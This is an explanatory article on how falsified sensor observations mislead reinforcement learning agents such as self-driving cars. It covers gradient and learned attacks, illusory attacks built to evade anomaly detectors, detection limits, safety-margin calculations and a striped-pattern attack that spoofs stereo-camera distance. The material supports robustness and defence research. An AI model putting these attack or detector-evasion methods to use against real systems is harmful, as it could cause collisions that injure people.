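# How falsified observations make reinforcement learning agents act overconfidently near danger

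## How an attacker can alter what an agent observes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for what follows, and training adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Once trained, the program chooses its actions from what its sensors or data feeds report, but the outcome depends on what is really there. In an observation attack, the attacker alters the report without changing the world, so the program takes an action that would suit a different situation. Near a hazard, for example, a self-driving car might hold its speed when it should brake.

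### Agents, rewards and costs

A self-driving car is approaching a lorry that has stopped in its lane. The driving program is the agent. The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including that the lorry is 40 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 8 metres per second. The observation is what the agent receives through cameras, radar or lidar. Sensors are imprecise, so the observation can differ from the state even without an attacker (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*). The agent uses the observation to choose an action, such as braking or keeping its speed. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, such as a point for each metre travelled towards the destination.

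A policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning it is usually a neural network that outputs either one action or a probability for each action. A policy that maximised only the next reward would drive into the lorry, so training aims to maximise the sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the same expected sum after taking action a in s and then following the policy. Many agents compute Q for each available action and take the action with the highest value. At 40 metres from the lorry, a well-trained Q ranks braking above keeping speed.

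Designers can fold safety into the reward by subtracting points for a crash, but the agent may then trade crashes against progress. Safe reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, use the common form, in which a second signal, the cost, counts safety violations. The task is then to

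maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ,

where V_r is the expected discounted sum of rewards, V_c is the same sum for cost, and κ is the limit. Both are expectations, so the limit binds on average and a single drive may still break it. Separating the signals also changes what an attacker can aim for. Where reward is the only measure, doing damage means lowering it. In the constrained problem an attacker can push the cost over κ while the reward holds steady or even rises, as in the maximum-reward attack that Liu and colleagues propose.

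### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) added an adversary to this model and called the result the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP.

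At each step, the adversary knows the true state s and picks a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The agent receives ν(s), the perceived state, and draws its action from π(a | ν(s)). The action takes effect in the true state s, and the reward also depends on s. If the lorry is at 40 metres and the agent receives 45, the car acts as it would at 45 metres, but what happens next depends on the true distance of 40.

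For a given policy, the value under the worst possible adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

Only the policy uses the false state ŝ, while everything else depends on the true state s. The value after an attack therefore differs from the value of the state the attacker displayed, as Liu and colleagues point out for cost. For example, a car that is falsely shown an empty road still collects the returns of the road it is actually on.

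With the policy fixed, repeated substitution into this equation converges on Ṽ. The adversary's task is then an ordinary Markov decision process in which the actions are false observations and the rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed, so an attacker can use reinforcement learning to learn the attack. Finding the best policy for the agent is harder. The partially observable Markov decision process, a textbook model for agents with imperfect sensors, assumes fixed probabilities for each observation. In an SA-MDP, those probabilities depend on the adversary's strategy, as Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*. The agent therefore faces an opponent in a game and cannot treat the false observations as noise with known statistics.

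### The ε-ball

If the attacker could show the agent anything, the problem would be trivial, so B(s) must be limited. Most work uses a ball of radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker change every number in the observation at once, but none by more than ε. The radius ε is called the perturbation budget. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 1/255 allows a change of one brightness level per pixel. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, a 2025 paper on training against such attacks, still uses the ℓ∞ ball.

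An ℓ₁ norm limit instead caps the total change, so an attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) computed such a perturbation for the video game Pong that added a fake ball below the real one. At equal ε, their ℓ₁ attacks lowered scores the most.

The ball is mathematically convenient, but how well it describes a real attacker depends on the input. For a distance reading, ε is an error in metres. For an image, ε has no such physical meaning, and a picture with the lorry removed may lie far outside any small ball yet look ordinary. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that defences built on diffusion models, a type of image-generating network, now weaken attacks limited to the ball even when ε is large. An agent that withstands those attacks may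 still be vulnerable to changes outside the ball.

### Finding a harmful perturbation

Suppose the car's agent receives two numbers: the distance x₁ in units of 100 metres, and the closing speed x₂ in units of 20 metres per second. Suppose it brakes whenever

g(x) = 1 − 4x₁ + 2x₂

is positive. In the true state both inputs equal 0.4, g is 0.2, and the car brakes. An attacker with ε = 0.05 wants g as low as possible. Since g falls with distance and rises with closing speed, the attacker raises the first input by the full 0.05 and lowers the second by the full 0.05. That takes 0.05 × (4 + 2) = 0.3 off g, which drops to −0.1, and the car keeps its speed. The agent has received a lorry at 45 metres with the gap closing at 7 metres per second.

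The attacker changes each input in a direction that depends only on the sign of its slope, and the sizes of the slopes add up across inputs. The policies that Huang and colleagues attacked take in four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so changes that are each far too small to notice can add up to a large shift in the output.

A neural network is not linear, but over short distances it often behaves almost as if it were. The fast gradient sign method exploits this. The attacker defines a loss J that is small when the policy puts all its weight on its currently preferred action, computes the gradient of J with respect to the input x, and adds

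η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

This one step pushes the agent away from its preferred action but doesn't control which action it takes instead. It also relies on the preferred action being a good one. For agents that always take the action with the highest Q-value, the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere, so Huang and colleagues first converted the Q-values into smooth probabilities.

They published these results in February 2017 as the first attacks on deep policies that were already trained and in use. On four Atari games, a perturbation budget of ε = 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. An 8-bit image file can't store a change that small, so an attacker would have to insert it after the system had converted the image to floating-point numbers. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently attacked a Pong agent and found gradient-based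 perturbations an order of magnitude more effective than random noise.

Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Starting from s⁰ = s, with step size α, the attacker repeats

sᵏ⁺¹ = Proj[ sᵏ − α ∇ Q(s, π(sᵏ)) ],

where the gradient is with respect to sᵏ and Proj pulls the result back into B(s) whenever a step leaves it. The first argument of Q stays at the true state s throughout, because the false observation affects only which action the agent takes, and that action has its consequences in s. An earlier version of the attack put the false state in both places, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful.

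How robust an agent appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it, and an agent that withstands a gradient attack may still fail under a stronger one. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues measured an average reward of 3,168 without attack. With the same ε for every attack, the reward was 2,915 under random noise, 1,799 under a gradient attack through a learned value function, and 734 under a combination of two attacks they designed. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested a standard agent on a small navigation task. Its average return was 4.08 with no attack and 4.06 under an attack using ten gradient steps. The return fell to −20.75 when the attacker instead tried 32 candidate observations and kept the one that led the agent to the worst action in the true state.

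### What the attacker knows and can reach

The gradient formulas assume a white-box attacker, who has the policy's architecture and weights, whereas a black-box attacker has neither. Demontis and colleagues add a grey-box category for partial knowledge and regard the white-box case as often unrealistic but useful for estimating the worst damage. Researchers use these labels inconsistently. The "black-box" attackers of Huang and colleagues, for example, had access to the training environment. They trained their own policy for the same game, computed perturbations on it, and used them against the target policy. The damage was smaller than with full access but still considerable for most games.

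An attacker who can run the agent many times does not need gradients. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) treated the agent as part of the environment and trained a second network to choose the perturbations, following the fixed-policy argument of their earlier paper. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the attack cut average reward from 5,687 to −872 by making the robot move away from its goal. The strongest previous attack had cut the reward to 268, leaving the robot close to a standstill. The new attack is "black-box" only in that the attacker does not know the agent's network; it still has full access to the data stream, reading the true state and writing the observation at every step.

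A digital attacker needs access to the agent's systems to change numbers on their way from sensor to policy, while a physical attacker changes what the sensor records. Huang and colleagues suggested paint on a road surface to mislead a lane-following car, and Demontis and colleagues describe printed patches and added objects, which require no entry into the vehicle's systems. Physical attacks are harder to sustain because changes in lighting and viewpoint can weaken them, according to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

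In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) start from the objection that an attacker usually cannot edit another agent's observations. They trained opponents that reliably beat well-trained simulated humanoid robots by making seemingly random movements. The victims' observations were genuine, but the opponent's behavior was strange. This attack strictly falls outside the SA-MDP because the opponent's movements also change the true state. Road paint is a borderline case because it adds something to the world but leaves the lane and the obstacles where they were.

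### Two sources of failure

Zhang and colleagues attacked a Pong agent that won every game by 21 points, the maximum margin. When the attack changed each pixel by at most one brightness level (ε = 1/255), the agent lost every game by the same margin. Such a small change doesn't hide the ball's position, so the fault lies in the network, whose output changes sharply in response to differences that carry no information. A network trained to keep its choice constant under such changes still scored the full 21 points under the same attack, which supports this explanation.

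A second kind of failure would remain even if the network were perfect. When B(s) contains several states that call for different actions, the agent can't tell from its observation which action is right. A three-state example in the same 2020 paper shows this. In state 1 only action 2 earns a reward, and in states 2 and 3 only action 1 does. Without an adversary, an agent that always picks the rewarded action for the state it observes has a value of 100. An adversary that may display any state as any other shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The agent's every choice is then wrong, and its value is 0. An agent that picks either action with equal probability at each step has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its observations.

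Zhang and colleagues (2021) make the same point with a gridworld, a map of cells with a start, a target worth +1, and traps that give a reward of -1 each time the agent enters one. The agent follows an exactly computed policy stored in a table, with no neural network. Without an attack, it reaches the target. An adversary that can replace the agent's true cell with a neighbouring one in its observations can make it enter a trap repeatedly, so that its undiscounted losses grow without limit. For example, if a trap lies immediately to the right of the agent, the adversary can report the cell above, from which moving right is the best step toward the target. The agent looks up the correct action for that cell, moves right, and enters the trap, even though the table contains no errors to fix.

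Venkatesh and colleagues repeated the experiment in a similar setting, with a learned table on a five-by-five grid, over 500 training runs. The agent loses 1 point per move, earns 10 for reaching a gold cell and loses 10 for reaching a bomb, and either cell ends the episode. Average return was 7.35 without attack and −612 when attackers trained against this kind of agent could shift its observed position by one cell. Most of that loss must come from hundreds of wasted moves as the agent circles under false reports, since the bomb subtracts only 10 points and can be reached only once per episode. The result shows that accurate values do not protect an agent, but it does not reliably indicate how often the agent reached the bomb.

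An agent with memory can recover part of what the attacker hides. A single report may be off by one cell, but the agent knows its own moves and can use a sequence of reports and moves to rule out many positions. For their gridworld, Zhang and colleagues used a solver for partially observable problems to compute a policy with eight internal memory states, which earned close to the full reward under the attack that had defeated the table-based policy. However, the solver was given the behaviour of one fixed adversary. An adversary that can respond to the agent's use of memory will change its false reports, and Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that in some SA-MDPs no policy, however much memory it has, is best from every starting state. The three-state example shows the same problem for agents without memory. Always taking action 1 earns the full 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state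 1, while always taking action 2 earns something from state 1 but gives up most of the value of the other two.

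## What it means for an agent to be overconfident

"Overconfident" could refer to several different quantities inside an agent, and an attack can raise one of them while lowering another. The car in the earlier example seems overconfident when it observes a lorry at 45 metres instead of 40 and keeps its speed, but someone watching can see only the car's speed, not any of these quantities.

### Confidence signals inside the agent

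Action preference is how strongly the policy favours one action over the rest. If the policy outputs probabilities, the simplest measure is the gap between the two likeliest actions,

π(a₁ | o) − π(a₂ | o),

where o is the observation. Entropy takes all the actions into account:

H(o) = −Σₐ π(a | o) log π(a | o).

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when every action is equally likely. With three actions and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10. If the action is a continuous quantity such as braking force, the policy often outputs a bell curve, whose entropy depends only on its width. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value has no action probabilities, so the gap Q(o, a₁) − Q(o, a₂) replaces entropy. This gap is in units of reward, so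 it means little outside its own task.

The value estimate is the future reward the agent expects from the perceived state,

V(o) = Σₐ π(a | o) Q(o, a).

A high value near a hazard means that the agent's forecast gives little weight to a crash. This shows optimism, not a strong preference for one action. The value is high on an open road even if the agent is indifferent between two lanes. It is low just before a collision, even if the agent strongly prefers to brake. An ordinary value also doesn't show that the agent is familiar with the situation. For example, *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving a never-seen state the average value of the known ones, so its initial value is unremarkable.

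Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to a lack of training data. It differs from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, such as whether a pedestrian will step out, and which more data cannot remove. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble: K copies of a network with different random starting weights, often on different samples of the data. The estimate is the variance of their answers,

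u²(o, a) = (1/K) Σₖ [Qₖ(o, a) − Q̄(o, a)]²,

where Q̄ is their mean. Where data were plentiful, training pushed all the copies towards the same answer. Elsewhere each copy extrapolates in its own way and the answers scatter. If five networks value keeping speed at 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, then u is 0.14. If they value it at −2, 4, 9, 14 and 15, u is 6.4.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar estimate from one network. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units on each training pass, normally to stop the network from memorising its data. The designer leaves it on after training, runs the same observation through the network many times and takes the variance of the outputs as the estimate. Each pass uses a slightly different network, so *When to ASK* (2026) calls the method an implicit ensemble. If each pass outputs both a mean and a variance for the action, the designer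 can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For a robot that navigates among people, *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the variance of the means as epistemic uncertainty and the mean of the variances as aleatoric uncertainty.

These estimates vary widely in how well they work. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of simple control tasks and measured how well uncertainty separated the altered versions from the original, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ensemble reached 0.993 when the pole was four times its usual length. On a pendulum task, the ensemble's best score was 0.619, below Monte Carlo dropout's 0.727. These are each method's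 best results across many altered versions, so typical performance was lower. In an imitation-learning experiment, *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) found that for one type of learner, the ensemble's variance often stayed below its warning threshold, so it almost never signalled a problem. Low disagreement is therefore only weak evidence that a situation is familiar.

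### Why speed is not evidence of confidence

Keeping speed near an obstacle or braking late is a behavioural sign of overconfidence, but it shows only which action the agent chose, not how strongly the agent preferred it. The two-input car from the previous section brakes when g is positive. Suppose its policy gives braking a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) and the car takes the more likely action. With the lorry at 40 metres and no attack, g is 0.2, so the probability of braking is 0.55 and that of keeping speed is 0.45. The attack with ε = 0.05 lowers g to −0.1. The car then keeps its speed, but the two probabilities differ by only 0.05, so the agent is close to indifferent.

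An attacker with ε = 0.25 can make a lorry appear to be 65 metres away, with the gap closing at 3 metres per second. Then g is −1.3 and keeping speed leads by 0.57. The lead is 0.60 when a lorry really is 80 metres away and the gap is really closing at 8 metres per second. The two attacked cars drive identically, but only the second has roughly the same action preference as a car on a safe road.

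The agent's value and uncertainty estimates are just as hard to infer from speed. A standard agent has no rule that slows the car when the ensemble disagrees, so it can keep its speed while its uncertainty u is very high. Collision counts and speed traces are evidence of how dangerous an action is, but any claim about confidence also requires the agent's own outputs.

### A working definition

The literature has no agreed definition of overconfident action near danger. The one below is this text's own. An agent acts overconfidently near danger when

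1. the true safety margin, meaning the error in distance, time or number of wrong actions that the situation can still absorb before a violation, is small;
2. the action would be acceptable only at a larger margin; and
3. the agent's confidence signals do not fall below the level they have when the same action really is safe.

Higher epistemic uncertainty, u, means lower confidence, so for this signal "do not fall" means that u does not rise. The signals can disagree, so a claim of overconfidence should name the signal it is based on. By this definition, the car under the small attack acts dangerously but is not overconfident in its action preference, while the car under the larger attack nearly is.

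The definition excludes several other kinds of crash, including those where an attack makes the agent hesitant or erratic. An attack can do this by raising the policy's entropy, as one in *ARB4WM* (2026) does. A car that wavers between braking and accelerating may also hit the lorry, but it isn't overconfident, because its action preference has fallen.

Value overestimation arises in training even without an attacker. Q-learning, a standard training method, builds its targets from the highest Q-value available in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If two actions are each worth 0 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate averages 0.5. The problem is worse when an agent learns only from recorded data, because it never tries the actions it overrates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward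 Hacking* (2026) describes conservative Q-learning, which counters this by penalising the Q-values of actions outside the data.

Designers can also deliberately make an agent willing to take risks, by giving extra weight to the best outcomes or setting a loose cost limit. Such an agent may estimate the chance of a crash correctly and still take the risk.

To separate these cases from the effect of an attack, an experimenter can give the agent the true observation. If the agent still does not slow down at 40 metres, the attack is not needed to explain the action. The experimenter can then compare the agent's value estimate with the returns it collects. This helps to distinguish overestimation from a willingness to take risks, because an agent that overestimates expects higher returns than it gets.

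### Does confidence fall under attack?

One recent result suggests that reinforcement learning might itself limit overconfidence. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same image classifiers in two ways. The supervised version learned directly from the correct labels. The reinforcement learning version took the image as its observation, chose a label as its action, and earned a reward of 1 if the label was correct. During training, it picked a label at random half the time.

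On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a six-layer network scored 90.7% with supervised training and 88.5% with reinforcement learning. After a gradient attack of 250 steps, the scores fell to 5.0% and 55.8%, respectively. Zou and colleagues also plotted entropy against perturbation size for this network and dataset. The reinforcement learning version had higher entropy than the supervised one at every perturbation size, and it remained less certain even when its answer was wrong.

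Their explanation is that reinforcement learning leaves the attacker with small, unstable gradients. On the supervised network, successive attack gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the network trained with reinforcement learning, the similarity was about −0.2, so the steps partly undid one another and the wrong class's score rose slowly. If so, the high entropy may mainly reflect an attack that stalled halfway.

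Results with other attacks support this reading. Under a stronger gradient attack with an adaptive step size, accuracy was 16.7% with reinforcement learning and 15.4% with supervised training. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it was 15.8% with reinforcement learning and 13.4% with supervised training. When the attacker computed the perturbations on the supervised network and transferred them, the network trained by reinforcement learning scored 8.3%. The weaknesses remain, and the entropy advantage may shrink along with the accuracy advantage once an attacker finds them.

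The experiment also leaves out most of what matters in control. Each image is a one-step task, so a wrong label does not bring the network closer to a hazard, and there is no future reward to misjudge. The experiment compares the entropy levels of two training methods, whereas the working definition depends on whether one agent's confidence drops below its normal level. Also, a car that always takes its most likely action drives the same way whether its entropy is high or low.

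### When the false observation looks ordinary

Now suppose the attacker shows the car an empty road just like thousands in its training data, while the lorry stands 40 metres ahead. Let c(o) be any signal computed from the current observation alone, such as entropy, value or ensemble variance. If the false observation ν(s) is identical to the observation o′ from a truly safe state, then

c(ν(s)) = c(o′),

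because the same function receives the same input. Keeping speed is the preferred action, the value is high, and the ensemble agrees because all its members trained on many such roads. The pixel noise of the earlier attacks may at least produce an image unlike the training data, which gives an ensemble some chance of disagreeing. An ordinary image removes that chance.

All three conditions of the definition hold, yet the agent is right to be confident given its observation. Better calibration would not help, because an agent can be correct on 999 of every 1,000 empty-road observations in normal driving and still be wrong every time the attacker supplies one. No signal computed from that single observation can reveal the error, so the agent needs more information, from earlier time steps or another sensor.

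### What history adds

A false observation has to be plausible both on its own and after the previous one. For example, a lorry that was 40 metres ahead a moment ago cannot vanish. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) makes this point in a study of attacks on a power system. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) used this requirement to build a detector. They trained a small network to predict each observation from the previous observation and action, and flagged an episode whenever the prediction error passed a threshold, which they set to give false alarms in about 3% of normal episodes. In CartPole, a standard attack cut the agent's score from 500 to 9.3, but the detector flagged 99.7% of the attacked episodes.

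They then designed attacks to evade such detectors. In a perfect illusory attack, every sequence of observations and actions is exactly as probable as it would be without the attacker:

P(τ | attack) = P(τ | no attack),

where τ is the whole sequence. For CartPole, the attacker reads the true starting state, reverses all its signs and displays the mirror image. Starting states are symmetric around zero, so the mirrored start is just as likely as the real one. From then on the attacker simulates the normal physics from the false start, using the agent's actions. The agent balances the simulated pole with pushes that topple the real one. The average score was 30, and the detector flagged 3.1% of episodes, the same rate as without an attack. A better detector would do no better, since even a confidence signal computed from the full history has its usual distribution.

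Perfect illusory attacks do not exist in every environment. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove this with a small example in which a fixed sequence of moves always reaches the goal, so the agent can ignore its observations. The damage also varies, and on Hopper, the one-legged robot, the perfect attack lowered the score only from 958 to 679. In driving, much would depend on when the attack begins, because it can hide a lorry without breaking continuity only if it starts before the lorry comes into view.

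A relaxed version of the attack penalises observations that depart from the normal physics but does not require a perfect match. On CartPole, it cut the score to 9.0, and the detector flagged 3.7% of episodes. Ten people watched short clips of CartPole and a pendulum, and judged 32% of the clips with this attack suspicious, compared with 34% of unattacked clips and 81% of clips with standard attacks. The relaxed attack can still leave unusual correlations over several steps, which a more thorough detector could in principle find.

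Evading detection can weaken an attack. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) tested attacks on a robot model that predicts future images before acting, with a detector that uses the model itself to check whether those predictions look normal. When the attacker also optimised to evade the detector, the measured corruption of the predictions fell from 0.279 to 0.064. But the relaxed illusory attack lost no strength on CartPole, because the attacker could find a false sequence of observations that was both consistent and harmful.

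An agent that has learned values but no model of the physics can still use its history. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who steers the real system while feeding the agent observations simulated from a learned model. After each step the agent computes

d = Q(o, a) − r − γV(o′),

which is the value it predicted minus the reward and the discounted value of the next observation. It averages d separately for each pair of observation and action. In normal operation these averages stay small, but errors in the attacker's simulation push them away from zero. Let e be an upper bound on the error in the agent's Q-values, and let Φ be the smallest shift that the attacker's errors cause in any of the averages. The test guarantees detection without false alarms, with high probability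 and given a long enough record, if and only if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)e.

With γ = 0.9, the shift must exceed 3.8 times e. In effect, the agent's model of the system must be more accurate than the attacker's. An attacker with a perfect simulation has Φ = 0 and escapes the test however long the record is, which agrees with the result on perfect illusory attacks. The test is also limited by its need for a long record. An industrial plant may run for months on false readings, but a car 40 metres from a lorry and closing at 8 metres per second has only five seconds before it collides.

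### What a second sensor adds

Franzmeyer and colleagues use the term "reality feedback" for any part of the observation that the attacker cannot change. In CartPole, the agent observes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The researchers protected either the cart readings or the pole readings. An ordinary agent did not benefit, scoring 8.8 with true cart readings and 9.8 with true pole readings. An agent trained against an illusory attacker scored 16 with true cart readings and 182 with true pole readings.

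The protected channel therefore has to carry information about the hazard, and the agent has to learn to rely on it when the channels conflict. In the car example, a trustworthy radar distance would correspond to the pole readings, while a trustworthy speedometer would be closer to the cart readings because it doesn't measure anything about the lorry. Even with the pole readings protected, the trained agent reached only a little over a third of the score of 500 achieved without an attack.

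## How close danger is, and how close it appears

By the working definition above, an agent is overconfident near danger only if its true safety margin is small. Researchers measure that margin in metres, seconds, expected cost or number of mistakes, and the same scene can be close to danger by one measure and far from it by another. Every measure is calculated from the state, so an agent that receives a false observation gets a false margin.

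### Unsafe states and doomed states

Let h(s) be the clearance between the car and the nearest obstacle in state s, negative if they overlap. The unsafe set contains every state with h(s) < 0. This set is too small to serve as a warning. A car heading towards a wall one metre away at 15 metres per second is still outside the set, but braking can no longer prevent a collision.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, adds these doomed states. In the form that *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, uses, each state gets the value

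m(s) = max over π of min over t of h(sₜ).

m(s) is the smallest clearance the car will have from state s onward if it follows the policy that keeps that clearance as large as possible. If m(s) is negative, every policy ends in failure.

For a car heading straight at a stationary obstacle, with no room to steer, the best policy is full braking. With distance d, speed v and maximum deceleration a, the value is

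m = d − v²/2a.

The safety margin in metres is m, and v²/2a is the minimum stopping distance, one of many measures that *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) reviews. A realistic value for the deceleration a is 7.6 metres per second squared, since *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) reports that the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping models a careful human driver who brakes at 7.59. The lorry in the earlier sections was 40 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 8 metres per second. A car braking at 7.6 needs 4.2 metres to stop from that speed, so its margin was 35.8 metres. Keeping its speed at that moment was a mistake, but the car had ample room to correct it and would crash only if the attack continued.

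The formula for m ignores reaction time and assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. In the UN model, deceleration builds up over about 0.6 seconds, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 19 metres to stop instead of 14.8. Grip matters even more, because halving the deceleration a doubles the stopping distance. On slippery roads, a swerve that clears the obstacle may send the car into a skid. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, therefore combined clearance with a limit on sideways sliding and learned the resulting safe set from recordings of extreme driving.

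A state counts as doomed if some disturbance would defeat every possible control. These disturbances act on the car's motion, through bumps in the road or errors in the vehicle model. A false distance reading instead gives the motion model the wrong starting point, so the calculation can classify a doomed state as safe.

### Time to collision

Time to collision is the time left until impact if everyone keeps the same course and speed. For the lorry it is 40/8 = 5 seconds. It is easy to compute, but it leaves out the distance the car needs to stop. With a time to collision of one second, a car travelling at 7.5 metres per second has a gap of 7.5 metres and needs 3.7 metres to stop, while at 30 metres per second it has a gap of 30 metres and needs 59. A related measure, time to brake, includes stopping distance. It is the time left until the last moment at which braking still works, which in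 the simple case is m/v.

Time to collision is also calculated on the assumption that everyone carries on as before. A car that follows five metres behind a lorry at equal speed has an infinite time to collision, although it would have almost no room if the lorry braked. Pedestrians are even harder to predict, because they can turn or stop at once. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested the measure on simulated accident scenes. When time to collision marked a pedestrian as critical, it was right 99% of the time, but it found only 3% of the critical pedestrians. Another time-based measure, time to accident, found 97% of them, but only 9% of those it marked were critical. Time to collision found so few partly because the labels were cautious and counted anyone who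 could walk into the car's path as critical. Still, a long time to collision is poor evidence that a scene is safe, even when every observation is true.

### A four-metre error

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Braking at 7.6 metres per second squared, it needs 15²/(2 × 7.6) = 14.8 metres to stop. It brakes fully once the perceived distance falls to 16 metres, which leaves a margin of 1.2 metres.

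If an attacker adds 4 metres to every distance reading, the car perceives 16 metres and starts braking when the obstacle is only 12 metres away. Its perceived margin is 1.2 metres, but its true margin is −2.8 metres, so it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 7.6 × 12), or about 6.5 metres per second. If the attacker instead subtracts 4 metres, the car starts braking at a true distance of 20 metres and stops 5.2 metres short of the obstacle. This braking is early, and unnecessary if the road ahead was about to clear.

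| Error in perceived distance | True distance when braking starts | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 m | 20 m | stops 5.2 m short |
| none | 16 m | stops 1.2 m short |
| +1 m | 15 m | stops 0.2 m short |
| +2 m | 14 m | hits at 3.5 m/s |
| +4 m | 12 m | hits at 6.5 m/s |
| +8 m | 8 m | hits at 10.2 m/s |
| +16 m or more | does not brake | hits at 15 m/s |

Errors up to 1.2 metres cause no collision. Beyond that, the impact speed for an error e is √(2a(e − 1.2)), which rises most steeply just above 1.2 metres, so an error of 2 metres gives a collision at 3.5 metres per second. A perturbation budget of ε = 4 metres allows errors in both directions, but only readings that are too long cause this crash. An average error is misleading for the same reason. If the readings are 4 metres too long on half the approaches and 4 metres too short on the rest, the average error is zero, but the car crashes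 half the time.

A false speed can do similar damage. Suppose the car computes its stopping distance from its measured speed and starts braking when the obstacle is 1.2 metres beyond that distance. If the attacker reports 13 metres per second instead of 15, the computed stopping distance drops from 14.8 to 11.1 metres. The car then starts braking 12.3 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 6.1 metres per second. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, understating the speed by 13% understates the stopping distance by about a quarter.

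Even a very brief attack can cause a collision if it happens close to the obstacle. The car covers its margin of 1.2 metres in 0.08 seconds, so an attacker who delays braking for slightly longer than that makes the collision unavoidable. The same error 100 metres from the obstacle does no harm if it ends in time for the car to brake, which is why attackers time their attacks carefully. A designer who knows the attacker's budget can add it to the braking distance, which is the simplest example of acting on the worst case.

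The example also shows the difference between what the car could do and what this agent will do. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which an agent following that policy never enters the unsafe set. A car 100 metres away could easily stop, so m is large and positive. But if the attacker adds 4 metres throughout the approach, this agent will crash from there. The attack has removed that state from the agent's feasible set without changing m.

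### Moving an obstacle with a striped pattern

Errors of several metres are within reach of a physical attack. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. It finds the same feature in both images and computes the distance from the sideways shift between them, as

distance = fB/δ,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and δ the shift in pixels. In a repeating pattern, such as stripes, each stripe looks like its neighbours, so the matching program may pair a stripe in one image with the wrong stripe in the other and compute a wrong distance.

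For a camera with f = 700 pixels and B = 12 centimetres, an object 12 metres away has a shift of 7 pixels. Reducing the shift by 1.75 pixels makes the object appear 16 metres away, which is the error in the braking example. Increasing it by the same amount makes the object appear 9.6 metres away, only 2.4 metres nearer than it is. The same matching error therefore produces a larger distance error when it makes the object appear farther away, which is the more dangerous direction.

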